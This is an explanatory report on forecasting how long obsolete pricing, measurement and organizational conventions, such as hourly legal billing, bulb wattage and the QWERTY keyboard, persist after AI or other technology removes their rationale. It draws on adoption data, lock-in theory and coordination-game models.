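# Forecasting how long obsolete pricing, measurement and organizational conventions outlast AI

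## Conventions and the reasons behind them

American companies mostly pay their outside lawyers by the hour, as they have since the 1950s. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), 90% of legal spending is still billed at ordinary hourly rates. Software can now draft a brief or analyze a contract, and a brief that once took ten hours may take five or fewer. A firm that uses the software well therefore bills fewer hours. It can raise its rate to make up the difference, but few clients want to see $2,000 an hour next to a junior lawyer's name, even if that hour's work used to take ten. In interviews, clients told Thomson Reuters that they wanted firms to propose a new way of charging. Firms complained that clients convert any proposal back into hours and compare it with last year's rate.

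Law firms' billing changed little between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) gives figures from 8am, whose software handles billing and payments for more than 60,000 mostly American law firms. The share of those firms billing only by the hour rose from 46.6% to 47.7%, while flat fees slipped from 16% of invoices to 15%. These are mainly small and midsized firms, and one year is a short time to judge by, but the change was in the opposite direction from the one the industry had been predicting for most of a decade.

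Hourly billing is one of many conventions that can lose their original reason when a technology changes what is cheap or possible. Some disappear within months and others last for generations. Forecasting what AI will do to an industry requires some idea of how long its conventions will last, because an old way of charging or organizing can hold back the effects of a new tool long after everyone has it.

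### What a convention is

Most philosophers who write about conventions start from David Lewis, who in 1969 analyzed them as solutions to recurring coordination problems, in which people gain by matching what others do. American drivers, for example, keep to the right. No driver has a reason to switch alone, since that would cause a crash, but keeping to the left would have worked just as well if everyone had done it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis required that everyone conform and expect others to conform, that people have roughly the same preferences, that each person want everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone else does, and that some incompatible alternative could have filled the same role. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1996) more briefly defined a convention as behavior that is "customary,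 expected and self-enforcing", and included accounting rules and the forms of economic contracts among his examples.

Lewis's definition is too narrow for forecasting. Hourly billing would fail one of its conditions, because lawyers and their clients do not have the same preferences about a legal bill. Critics have found other cases that it leaves out. Margaret Gilbert pointed to the thank-you note after a dinner party, which may remain the convention in a circle of friends even when few of them still write one. Wayne Davis argued that fashions solve no coordination problem, because people do not usually care how others dress. *Convention for One* (2026) extends the idea to a single person, whose arbitrary habits coordinate a past self with a future one. A firm does something similar when it keeps timesheets so that this year's figures can be compared with last year's.

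In this report, a *convention* is, loosely, a shared way of pricing, measuring or organizing that people follow largely because others do, or because contracts and rules assume it. Its *rationale* is the practical reason it was once a good choice.

Lawyers charge by the hour in good part because neither they nor their clients can easily say what a piece of legal advice is worth. Alarie (2026) argued in *The billable hour is a trust contract. AI just broke the terms* that the hour was always a stand-in for something harder to measure. It was a tolerable one while more work reliably took more time.

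Light bulb wattage is an example of a measurement convention. For decades, American packages gave the wattage on the front, and shoppers read it as brightness. Watts measure energy use, but more watts did mean more light when nearly every bulb in the shop was incandescent. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a 60-watt incandescent bulb gives about 800 lumens (the unit of brightness), and an LED bulb gives the same amount of light from about 9 watts. A shopper who compares the two by wattage will get the wrong bulb. The FTC eventually ordered manufacturers to put lumens on the front of the package.

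The five-day office week is an organizational convention that made sense when files, telephones and colleagues were all in one building. By the late 2010s, shared documents and video calls had weakened that reason for many desk jobs, yet in 2019 Americans worked only about 5 to 7% of paid days at home. Lockdowns pushed the share to nearly 60% in the spring of 2020. WFH Research (2026), a project that surveys Americans about where they work, put it at about 26% for July 2026, not far below the level of mid-2023. The convention seems to have shifted because of a shock that moved everyone at once, some years after the tools became good enough. Because the figure is a share of days, it can't be used to tell how many people still go in five days a week. For nurses and machinists, the old reason for working on site never went away.

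### Measuring the lag

*Persistence time*, or simply the lag, is the number of years between the loss of a convention's rationale and a stated end point:

persistence time = year of the end point − year the rationale was lost

A forecast of when a convention will end needs a stated end point. The wattage convention for light bulbs is over in the United States if the end point is "the front of the package gives brightness in lumens", but not if it is "shoppers no longer think in watts". *Learn About Brightness*, a page from the government's Energy Star energy-efficiency program, tells buyers to look for lumens but adds that packages also carry phrases such as "60 watt replacement". This is a *hybrid arrangement*, in which the old convention survives with parts of the new one added. Hybrids are common, and a forecaster who has not decided beforehand whether a hybrid counts as an ending can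 claim to have been right whatever happens. For hourly billing, a usable end point is something like "hourly fees make up less than half of legal spending".

Persistence time is easy to confuse with what economists call the *adoption lag*, the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country. The adoption lag can be very short while the persistence time is very long, as seems to be the case with AI in law so far.

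### Invention, use, and the change of convention

People who disagree about how fast a technology is spreading are often talking about different events: its invention, the start of its use, or the change in the convention built around the older technology. These events can be years or decades apart, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the early part of the process more finely, into four stages: invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the social process by which use grows). A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, applied these terms to law firms: building the next language model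 is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool en masse is diffusion.

The scheme is useful, but its term "diffusion" covers both the use of a tool and changes in the conventions around it, and a forecaster of conventions has to separate the two. A law firm can use an AI research tool every day and still bill by the hour. In the survey behind Wolters Kluwer's *Making legal AI work* (2026), over 90% of legal professionals said they used at least one AI tool. Yet 90% of legal spending is still billed at hourly rates. Both figures come from companies that sell to lawyers, and using "at least one tool" could mean anything from an occasional query to most of a day's work. Even with a generous discount for that, AI use has clearly spread much further than any change in how lawyers charge.

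How much people use a tool matters as well as how many use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding from August 2024 that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that this use came to only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now far out of date, but the gap between them is still a reason to be wary of headline adoption numbers.

Each event therefore needs its own measure. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share the essay's title, Narayanan matches benchmarks to methods, uplift studies (which compare people's work with and without a tool) to products, surveys to early adoption, and economic indicators to the later stage when organizations adapt. For a convention, the best evidence is usually the paperwork it generates, such as invoices, labels, contracts and attendance records. The 8am figures are valuable because they count what firms actually billed, whereas a survey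 would have recorded what partners expected to do.

Factories could buy electric power soon after Edison opened his first central generating station, but the productivity gains did not appear in the statistics for nearly 40 years, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, who draw on the work of the economic historian Paul David. Factory owners found at first that electricity alone brought little benefit. The gains came once they redesigned the whole layout of the factory and changed how they trained and organized workers.

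Everett Rogers, the sociologist whose theory of how innovations spread is still the standard one, divided adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) summarizes that most failures within organizations come at implementation and confirmation, after the organization has decided to adopt.

### Lock-in, spread and the chance of ending

*Lock-in* is a state in which an arrangement stays because switching is costly or needs others to switch too, even if a better one exists. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example, though economists still argue over it. Railways are a plainer one. Young recalls that New South Wales and Victoria long had tracks of different widths, which forced a mechanical switch for every train between Sydney and Melbourne. The *switching cost*, meaning what a user must spend or lose to move to the alternative, included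 relaying track and altering rolling stock, and one state's spending would have been wasted if it had picked a width that its neighbor then abandoned. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, described the move from one technological regime to the next as path-dependent, meaning that where it leads depends partly on accidents along the way.

When a new practice does spread, its share of users usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it reaches the last holdouts. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) used this pattern to interpret early data on American firms, in which a small minority had adopted AI while construction firms, wholesalers and small businesses mostly had not. The curve is steep in the middle partly because of the *tipping point*, the share of users of the new practice above which others gain by switching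 too.

The simplest mathematical form of the curve is the logistic:

share at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which the share reaches half and k sets the speed. Suppose a new practice takes five years to go from 10% to 50% of users. On the same curve it needed about five and a half years to get from 1% to 10%, years in which most observers would have reported that nothing was happening. It will need another five to reach 90%, and five and a half more to reach 99%. So the old convention falls below half about ten and a half years after the new one reached 1%, and takes twice that long to all but vanish.

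A practice at 15% adoption may still be spreading, or it may have settled there for good. Flat legal fees could be a practice that has settled. In the 8am data, they made up 87.7% of invoices at traffic firms and 6.7% in civil litigation, which suggests that they are already standard where lawyers can predict the work and will spread further only if other work becomes predictable too.

The S-curve describes the share of people who have switched, while the *hazard rate* is the chance that a convention still in use ends within the next year. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the probability that the convention survives n more years is (1 − h)^n. At 5% a year, a convention has a 60% chance of lasting another decade, and its median remaining life is about thirteen and a half years. At 20% a year, the median drops to about three. Real hazard rates vary, rising when a crisis or a new law changes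 everyone's expectations at once, but a constant rate is a starting point for a forecast. Treating a convention's end as a matter of chance also has theoretical support. Young modeled conventions as a random process in which precedents accumulate, and derived predictions about how one convention displaces another.

### What holds a convention in place

A convention can last through mutual expectation, when each person follows it because the others do and would lose by being the only one to stop. It can last through interdependence, the degree to which changing one task forces changes in others, when nobody can replace it without rearranging the work around it. It can also last because contracts, incomes or rules depend on it, so that ending it would break an agreement, cost somebody money or require a regulator to act.

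Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, observed that several mechanisms often sustain a norm at once. The same is true of a billing practice or a working week, so removing one mechanism may have no visible effect.

### The forecaster's steps

A forecast of persistence time goes through six steps, in this order.

1. Test for obsolescence. Ask what the rationale was and whether the technology has really removed it. The hourly fee also protects a firm against a case that drags on, and software that drafts faster does not by itself make an opponent's behavior predictable.

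2. Date the loss. The clock starts when the rationale went, which is usually later than the invention of the technology and may differ from one part of an industry to another.

3. Find what holds the convention: mutual expectation, interdependence, contracts, incomes, rules, or some mixture of them.

4. Take a base rate. Assemble a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which to draw a starting estimate, and work out how long those conventions lasted. The set has to include any *censored case*, a convention that has not yet ended, so that only a minimum duration is known. Leaving such cases out makes conventions look shorter-lived than they are.

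5. Adjust for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the two positions. Proponents of rapid diffusion expect highly capable systems to adapt to each organization and solve their own deployment problems. Their opponents expect regulation, liability and organizational change to delay adoption however capable the systems become. The size of the adjustment depends on which supports from step three AI can actually weaken.

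6. State a distribution. A single year hides most of what the forecaster believes. With a constant hazard rate of 5%, the median is thirteen and a half years, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the convention will be gone in about two, and a one-in-ten chance that it will still be there in forty-five.

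## Deciding whether a convention is obsolete, and since when

Calling a convention obsolete while it still serves a purpose is the easiest way to spoil a forecast of how long it will persist. The forecaster then counts years of lag that never happened and expects an end that nobody has a reason to bring about. Much of the evidence against the QWERTY keyboard, for example, has turned out to be poor, though economists spent years teaching the keyboard as the standard case of a bad arrangement that people could not escape.

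### The argument that QWERTY was a mistake

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the QWERTY layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine printed on the underside of the paper, where the typist could not see, and the metal typebars that carried the letters tended to clash and stick when struck in quick succession. After a jam, the machine might print the same letter repeatedly before anyone noticed. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error until the typebars clashed less often. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout.

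QWERTY's lead was small at first. David estimated that the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon sold typewriters with no typebars to jam, some with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. By the mid-1890s, better engineering was removing the mechanical reason for QWERTY, but the industry settled on it in those same years.

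David gave three conditions to explain this. The first was technical interrelatedness. A typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire people who already knew its keyboard, and touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s, had developed on Remington's. The second was economies of scale. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists slightly more reason to learn QWERTY, and the cost of running an office on that layout fell as more people used it. The third was that the investment was nearly irreversible. A manufacturer could fit a different keyboard cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive, and employers had little reason to pay for training that the typist could take to another job, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

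These conditions would preserve a good layout as readily as a bad one. To show that QWERTY was bad, David compared it with the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that competition had driven the industry to standardize on "the wrong system".

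David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument about keyboards to organizations, reasoning that the codes and channels through which their members pass information resemble durable equipment. A billing code or reporting format could outlive its purpose much as a keyboard layout might, and a forecaster could be wrong about it in the same way.

### What the typing trials found

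In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the typing experiments and the early history of competing keyboards, and judged QWERTY about as good as any alternative. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*, they described their search for a Navy study that several scholars had cited. The Library of Congress and the National Archives did not seem to have it, but Liebowitz and Margolis finally found a copy with an organization called Dvorak International.

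In the study, fourteen Navy typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others took further training on QWERTY and gained 28% from a start of 29 words per minute. The report did not explain how the Navy chose either group, and it measured their gains differently. For the Dvorak typists it compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. The higher starting speed alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, said that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment.

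Strong ran his own trial for the General Services Administration, the agency that handles federal purchasing, and published it in 1956. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then kept training while ten QWERTY typists of matched skill practiced on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government against switching.

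Later measurements have been slightly more favorable to Dvorak. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on it in 1973 after 104 hours of training, while typists in a 1978 Oregon State University study were still slightly below their old speed after 100 hours. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated expert typing on a computer and found an advantage of around 5%. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found Dvorak 4.0% faster. All of these samples are small, and results for letter pairs may not carry over to prose. Still, most of the studies found an advantage of about 2 to 6%, far below the Navy's figure.

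The size of the gain decides whether retraining makes sense:

hours of typing needed to break even = hours of retraining ÷ proportional gain in output

By Western Electric's figures, a typist needs 4,000 hours of typing, or about two years full-time, to recover the 104 hours spent on training. Someone who types for an hour each working day needs sixteen years. At a gain of 5%, it takes about 2,100 hours. Some reviewers of the typing research have put Dvorak's advantage at 15 to 20% on short timed tests, and at 15% it takes about 700 hours, or four months of full-time typing. The Western Electric gain may be too high, because the study had no control group practicing on QWERTY, and experienced typists speed up with extra practice on any keyboard.

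Liebowitz and Margolis also asked why employers with large typing pools would have turned down an investment that, on the Navy's figures, repaid itself at least 23 times in a year. David's point about typists taking their skills elsewhere is a poor answer, since few typists leave within the ten days needed to recover the cost. It is a better answer if the gain is 5% and recovering the cost takes a year. The two arguments are therefore partly compatible. A large gain would probably have overcome the obstacles David described, and a small one would not have, but in that case staying with QWERTY also cost little.

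### Accident or design

An early Remington typewriter had about 44 typebars hanging in a ring, and neighboring bars jammed when a typist struck them one after the other. With 26 letters in the ring, some had to be neighbors. The economist Neil Kay proposed that Sholes made sure these were letters that rarely occur together in English. On the Remington No. 7 of 1896, the run of adjacent letters was QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK, and it is hard to think of many words in which any two of these neighbors appear side by side.

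Kay tested this by counting how often such pairs occur in books of the period. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that for Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, the 1873 layout produced 146 risky pairs, while Dvorak's layout on the same machine would have produced 2,358. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) repeated the test with *A Tale of Two Cities* and the later Remington, and found 158 pairs for QWERTY, 5,099 for Dvorak and 9,649 for an alphabetical keyboard. That is about one risky pair every 860 words on QWERTY and one every 14 words on the alphabetical keyboard. Kay also found that the German, French and Italian keyboards, which swap a few of QWERTY's letters, were efficient adaptations to their own languages.

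Galbraith and Kay also went to the archives and read roughly 600 letters, patent papers and other documents belonging to Sholes's partner, James Densmore. They argue that Sholes and Densmore designed the layout and kept the principle behind it as a trade secret. Sholes's 1878 patent shows the keyboard in a drawing but does not claim it. An inventor could patent a layout, as Dvorak later did, but claiming it would have meant explaining to competitors why it worked.

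The documents hardly mention the layout. Galbraith and Kay take this as a sign of secrecy, but it could be explained just as well by two busy men seeing the keyboard as one technical fix among dozens. The letter-pair counts are much stronger evidence than the documents, and they make it very unlikely that QWERTY was a poor layout for the machine it came with.

David had not quite said that QWERTY's design was an accident. In his account, too, Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from clashing. David's "historical accidents" were the early choices by buyers and typists that made one layout dominant, and his complaint was that it stayed after the clashes stopped mattering. Kay's test can't settle that complaint because it measures performance on a typebasket, which no modern keyboard has. The test is still useful to a forecaster because it gives an exact account of what QWERTY was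 for, which makes it possible to ask when that purpose disappeared.

Galbraith and Kay offer a separate reason for QWERTY's survival. Typists are faster when successive letters fall to different hands, and on QWERTY this happens for six of the ten most common letter pairs in English and four of the five most common groups of three. They found Dvorak and several other layouts less efficient by this measure. But fifteen letter groups are a small sample of English, and the direct measurements by Norman and Fisher and by West still slightly favor Dvorak. QWERTY is probably a little worse than the best known alternative for trained typists, and probably hardly different for most people, who type slowly and with a few fingers.

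### Whether a better arrangement was worth the cost

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided path-dependent outcomes into three degrees according to how much harm they do.

*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice lasts but leaves nobody worse off, as when a person parts their hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. In the second, people chose sensibly on what they knew but may regret the outcome, because they learned that another choice would have been better only after changing course had become expensive. The third is an avoidable mistake, in which people knew of a better arrangement and could have had it at a cost below its benefits, but did not get it. Liebowitz and Margolis call this last condition "remediability", a term they borrow from the economist Oliver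 Williamson.

Videocassettes show how the same history can fall under any of the three. Buyers had to settle on one format, and if VHS and its rival Betamax were equally good, choosing VHS did no harm. If Betamax had turned out to be better only after most people owned VHS machines, the outcome would have been unlucky. It would have been a mistake only if buyers could have known that Betamax was better, or if they knew it later and switching would have repaid its cost. David's claim about QWERTY was of this strongest kind, because a layout that repays its retraining cost in ten days is a better option that people know about and can afford.

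Most of the argument over QWERTY is about whether anyone knew of a better arrangement that was worth the cost of switching. Forecasters can ask the same question about a convention today. If the answer is yes, someone stands to make money by ending the convention, and its hazard rate should be higher than in an ordinary case. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that the owner of a better technology can subsidize its early users and recover the money from later ones. If the answer is no, the convention will probably last until something lowers the cost of switching, such as old equipment wearing out or a new generation learning something else.

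The test has a weakness. Liebowitz and Margolis reasonably count the cost of getting everyone to agree as part of the cost of switching, but this lets a defender of almost any surviving convention argue that switching must have cost too much, since people didn't switch. One of their own arguments comes close to this, when they take the commercial failure of rival keyboards as a sign that these had no real advantage. A forecaster can avoid this circular reasoning by estimating the cost and the gain from trials and prices before looking at what people did.

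### A checklist for obsolescence

For forecasting, a convention is *obsolete* once people who were all starting afresh would choose something else. By then its rationale is gone, but it may last for years because its users are not starting afresh. You can usually tell whether a convention is obsolete in five steps.

1. List everything the convention does. The list should come from people who use it, since outsiders tend to see one function and miss the rest. Admirers of Betamax remembered its picture quality and forgot recording time. When Sony's machine went on sale in 1975 a cassette held one hour, and the VHS cassette, which was larger, held two, enough for most films. Every time Betamax got a longer tape, VHS got a longer one still. Anyone who left recording time off the list would have judged the winner obsolete on arrival.

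2. Cross out whatever any shared arrangement would do equally well. QWERTY lets a typist sit down at a stranger's computer, which is valuable, but a universal Dvorak keyboard would allow the same. That benefit belongs in the price of switching. If it counted as part of the rationale, no convention that people share would ever be obsolete.

3. Go through what remains and ask which functions the technology has removed, and for whom. LEDs ended the use of wattage as a guide to brightness, but the number also tells a buyer how much electricity a bulb will use and whether a lamp can safely take it. Watts are obsolete as a measure of brightness and in good health as a measure of power.

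4. Name the alternative and find someone who uses it. A convention without a working replacement may be a nuisance, but nobody can switch away from it. The replacement has to cover every function left on the list, and its cost has to include whatever checking or correcting people must do before they trust it. That matters a great deal with AI, where a tool can produce a draft for almost nothing and a person may still spend an hour making sure the draft is right.

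5. Price the switch for the people who would have to make it. The break-even formula for typists carries over to any convention that requires learning. The price also includes records, software, contracts and the trouble of being out of step with everyone else for a while. Small amounts of familiarity count for more than one might expect. Norman and Fisher tested twelve students who were poor typists, and eleven of them were faster on QWERTY than on any of three unfamiliar keyboards, including two in alphabetical order.

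QWERTY is a doubtful case on this checklist. Its mechanical purpose is gone and a replacement, Dvorak, exists, but switching takes a trained typist a lot of effort relative to a gain of a few percent. Whether people starting afresh would pick Dvorak depends on how much they value that gain. If the studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 15% or more are right, QWERTY has been obsolete since the 1930s.

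The same steps can find obsolete conventions that nobody complains about. A weekly report that staff compile by hand may once have been a manager's only way to learn what had sold. If the manager can now see the figures on a screen at any time, and nobody uses the report to catch errors or start a conversation, the report has lost its rationale even if everyone is content to keep writing it.

### When the clock starts

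A forecaster who has decided that a convention is obsolete still needs to determine when it became so. The three usual candidates are when the alternative was invented, when it was first used in practice, and when it became cheaper than the old way for the same result. For QWERTY, the possible dates span more than a century.

| Possible start | Year | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Edison patents an electric print wheel that needs no typebars | 1872 | 154 |
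| First typewriter with visible printing goes on sale | 1895 | 131 |
| Remington stops making "blind" machines | 1915 | 111 |
| Dvorak and Dealey receive their patent | 1936 | 90 |
| IBM's Selectric replaces typebars with a ball | 1961 | 65 |
| The Apple IIc offers a switch between QWERTY and Dvorak | 1984 | 42 |

The date of invention is almost always too early to use as the date a convention became obsolete. For QWERTY, it comes before anyone had sold a typewriter with that layout, so the convention would have been obsolete before it started. Invention dates are still tempting with AI because every new model has an exact release date.

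The date of first practical use is better, and it is often the only date on record. For QWERTY that date would be 1895, when the Williams typewriter let typists see what they were typing and removed the upward-swinging typebasket. Even this date is arguable, because Galbraith and Kay note that two bars could still jam on the newer machines if they reached the paper together, and typebars did not begin to give way until the Selectric in 1961.

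The most useful starting point is the year in which the alternative became cheaper, or better for the same money, for a typical person starting afresh. This matches the definition of obsolescence and measures the lag from when there was something to gain by changing. Establishing that year also takes the most evidence, and for QWERTY it may never have arrived. A forecaster who includes QWERTY in a reference class as a lag of 131 years should know that other readings of the same evidence give 90 years or no lag.

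A new system can become cheaper for a new firm years before it becomes cheaper for an established one. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a firm will keep using old equipment as long as running it costs less than the full cost of the new. Suppose an old system costs $10 per invoice, $6 for software the firm has already bought and $4 to run, and a new system would cost $7 per invoice in all. A new firm picks the new system. An established firm rationally keeps the old one until the new system's cost falls below $4 or the old software needs replacing. The old convention should be dated as obsolete from when a new firm would choose the new system, because the years until the established firm follows are part of the lag being forecast.

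When the evidence does not allow a single year, a range will do. The forecast can then carry both ends forward.

### When the clock stops

An ending also has three natural dates: the first major defection, the moment when use falls below half, and the last use.

A *major defection* is a switch by a participant large enough to make others think about following. QWERTY came close to one in the 1940s, when the US Navy ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters after its own study, but the Treasury Department blocked the order. In the 1950s the federal government considered switching to Dvorak until Strong's trial ended the discussion. If either switch had gone through, other employers might have had to take Dvorak seriously. First defections are good early warnings for a forecaster but poor end points, because many are not followed by others.

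The last use of a convention is a poor marker because it comes too late and is too hard to observe. Nobody knows, for example, when the last office threw out its blind typewriters. Even where good records exist, the last holdout may be atypical. Telephone companies took so many decades to replace their operators with automatic switching that measuring to the first converted exchange gives a very different duration from measuring to the last.

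The best default end point for a convention is when it falls to half of use, provided the forecaster specifies how use is measured. Visible typewriters went on sale in 1895, and Galbraith and Kay date their dominance from about 1900, but Remington made blind machines until 1915. The blind design therefore lasted about five years after the alternative appeared if the end point is losing the market lead, and twenty if it is the end of production. Offices used blind machines for longer still, because typewriters keep working for years after sales stop. Sales change before the stock of machines in use, just as new contracts change before those already in force. For a pricing convention, share of spending is normally a better measure than share of customers, since a few large buyers can account for most of the spending.

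### Hybrids, and a sample question

Keyboards have had several hybrid arrangements. Between 1895 and 1905, makers of typewriters with the Ideal keyboard began to offer QWERTY as an option. In the 1980s, the Apple IIc had a switch that changed the keyboard to Dvorak, though David suspected that few owners would ever press it. Most computers now let people reassign any key. Galbraith and Kay found that people who do this on a full-size keyboard tend to be gamers who move keys such as Escape or Caps Lock but leave the letters where they are.

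These cases suggest counting what people do, regardless of what their equipment allows. For example, a computer with a Dvorak switch should be counted as QWERTY if nobody uses the switch.

It is best to split a hybrid when a forecaster can measure its parts separately. A customer who pays $600 a month in fixed fees and $400 for usage counts as 60% fixed, and someone who goes to the office three days out of five counts as 60% in the office. A majority rule would assign both entirely to the old convention, then entirely to the new one after a small change, which makes a gradual decline look sudden.

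Some hybrids won't split. The "60 watt replacement" on a bulb package is one of them, since half a phrase means nothing. Here the forecaster can go back to the list of functions and ask whether the old convention still does the old job. On the bulb package it does, because the phrase uses watts to tell shoppers how bright the bulb is. Under that rule the wattage convention is still alive, and its end is something a forecaster can ask about:

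> On December 1, 2035, will fewer than 50 of the 100 best-selling general-purpose LED bulbs on Home Depot's US website give a watt equivalent, such as "60 watt replacement", on the front of the package?

Anyone with a web browser could resolve this question in an afternoon. The wording fixes the date, the population and the threshold. It also counts a package that shows both the old convention and lumens as survival, which prevents a later dispute over whether the lumens had already ended the convention. A bulb that states only the power it draws, say 9 watts, would not count, because that number measures electricity use rather than brightness. The question should also name a second retailer to use if the first no longer ranks its products by sales.

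The forecaster should make the same count once before publishing the question. If the figure is already below 50, the convention has passed its end point, so there is nothing left to forecast.

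## Conventions held in place by mutual expectation

People often keep to an obsolete convention because the people they deal with still keep to it. Suppose the firms in a trade subcontract work to one another and price it by the hour. Software has made hours a poor measure of the work, and most of the firms would now do better with a fixed price per job. But a firm that quotes by the job will confuse partners whose budgets and approvals are based on hours, and it will probably lose some deals. Even if every firm wants to change, each may wait for the others to go first.

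### The coordination game

Economists call this a coordination game. Suppose a firm gains *a* (in thousands of dollars a year) if it and all its partners price by the hour, and *b* if they all price by the job. If two firms use different methods, the deal falls through and neither gains anything. Switching methods costs a firm *c*, for new templates, training and so on. Because *c* must be in the same units as *a* and *b*, a one-time cost has to be spread over the years in which the firm expects to benefit.

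Let p be the share of firms that already price by the job, and suppose firms meet at random. A firm that stays with hours can deal with a fraction 1 − p of the others, and a firm that switches can deal with a fraction p:

gain from staying = a(1 − p)

gain from switching = bp − c

Switching pays when bp − c is greater than a(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > (a + c) / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the tipping point. With a = 4, b = 6 and c = 2, it is 6/10 = 60%. If half the firms have switched, another firm gets 2 by keeping the old convention and 1 by switching. If 70% have switched, it gets 1.2 by keeping the old convention and 2.2 by switching.

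If the software improves until b = 12, the tipping point falls to 6/16, or 37.5%. Pricing by the job is then worth three times as much as pricing by the hour, but the first firm to try it still gives up 4, pays 2 and gets nothing back, as it would have before the improvement. The tipping point keeps falling as b grows but never reaches zero, and bringing it down to 10% would require b = 56, fourteen times the value of the old method.

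A new firm has no switching cost, so its tipping point is a/(a + b), which is 40% when b = 6 and 25% when b = 12. A trade with many new entrants should therefore change sooner than one in which the same firms deal with each other for decades. If switching back also costs 2, then with b = 6, firms that have adopted pricing by the job return to hourly pricing only when the share pricing by the job drops below 20%. Between 20% and 60%, no existing firm has a reason to switch in either direction, so a minority practice can persist alongside the old convention for years without growing or shrinking.

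In the example with b = 6, if every firm switched, each would end up with 6 − 2 = 4, which is what it had before. So the existing firms lose nothing by keeping the hourly convention, even though it is obsolete. With b = 12, each would end up with 10 if they all switched, but they could still be stuck with the hourly convention.

Most real firms deal with a few regular partners rather than meeting at random, so whether a firm switches depends on the share of those partners who have switched. A cluster of firms that mainly work with one another can switch long before 60% of the whole trade has switched.

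### How an early lead becomes permanent

The game starts with the old convention already in place. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, models how one arrangement comes to dominate. Arthur had set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it, the paper went through 14 rewrites before a journal published it.

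Two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable with every person who has chosen it. Each buyer chooses once, permanently. Suppose each buyer's favorite is worth 10 units more to them than the other technology, and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit. While the two technologies are within ten adopters of each other, everyone buys their favorite, and the lead drifts back and forth like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Once A is eleven ahead, even buyers who prefer B do better with A, and nobody buys B again. With these numbers, one technology wins after 121 buyers on average, but even someone who knew every buyer's preferences could not predict which one, because the order of arrival is unpredictable.

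B then falls steadily further behind. On the day A wins, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit would win back one of B's supporters. After another thousand people have bought A, it would take slightly more than 1,001 units. Arthur concluded that modest taxes and subsidies cannot undo this kind of lock-in, and a forecaster should similarly expect little from a late alternative that is only slightly cheaper.

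Buyers in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice, so the model explains how a convention gets established better than how it ends. It also depends on the benefits of a technology continuing to grow as more people adopt it. Arthur noted that if those benefits level off, both technologies can survive. That is probably true of many ways of charging. Once a few hundred clients understand flat fees, the next thousand add little benefit, and flat fees can coexist with hourly ones indefinitely.

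### Waiting for others to go first

Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, used the term *excess inertia* for cases where users stay with an old standard even though moving to a new one would be better overall. If the change has to be gradual, early movers face most of the incompatibility, which is nearly over by the time the late ones switch. They used *excess momentum* for the opposite case, in which newcomers may rush to a new standard and strand the people who invested in the old one.

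Farrell and Saloner had shown a year earlier, in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, that full information can make the inertia disappear. If ten firms decide one after another, with b = 12 as before, and all ten know that all would gain, the tenth will switch if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will switch if the first eight have. The same reasoning applies back to the first firm, which can switch safely because it knows the rest will follow. The reasoning fails if the firms are unsure about each other. A firm mildly in favor of changing may prefer to follow rather than lead, and ten such firms can wait for one another forever. Full information is also not enough if the change takes years, because the first firm loses from the mismatch for as long as it lasts.

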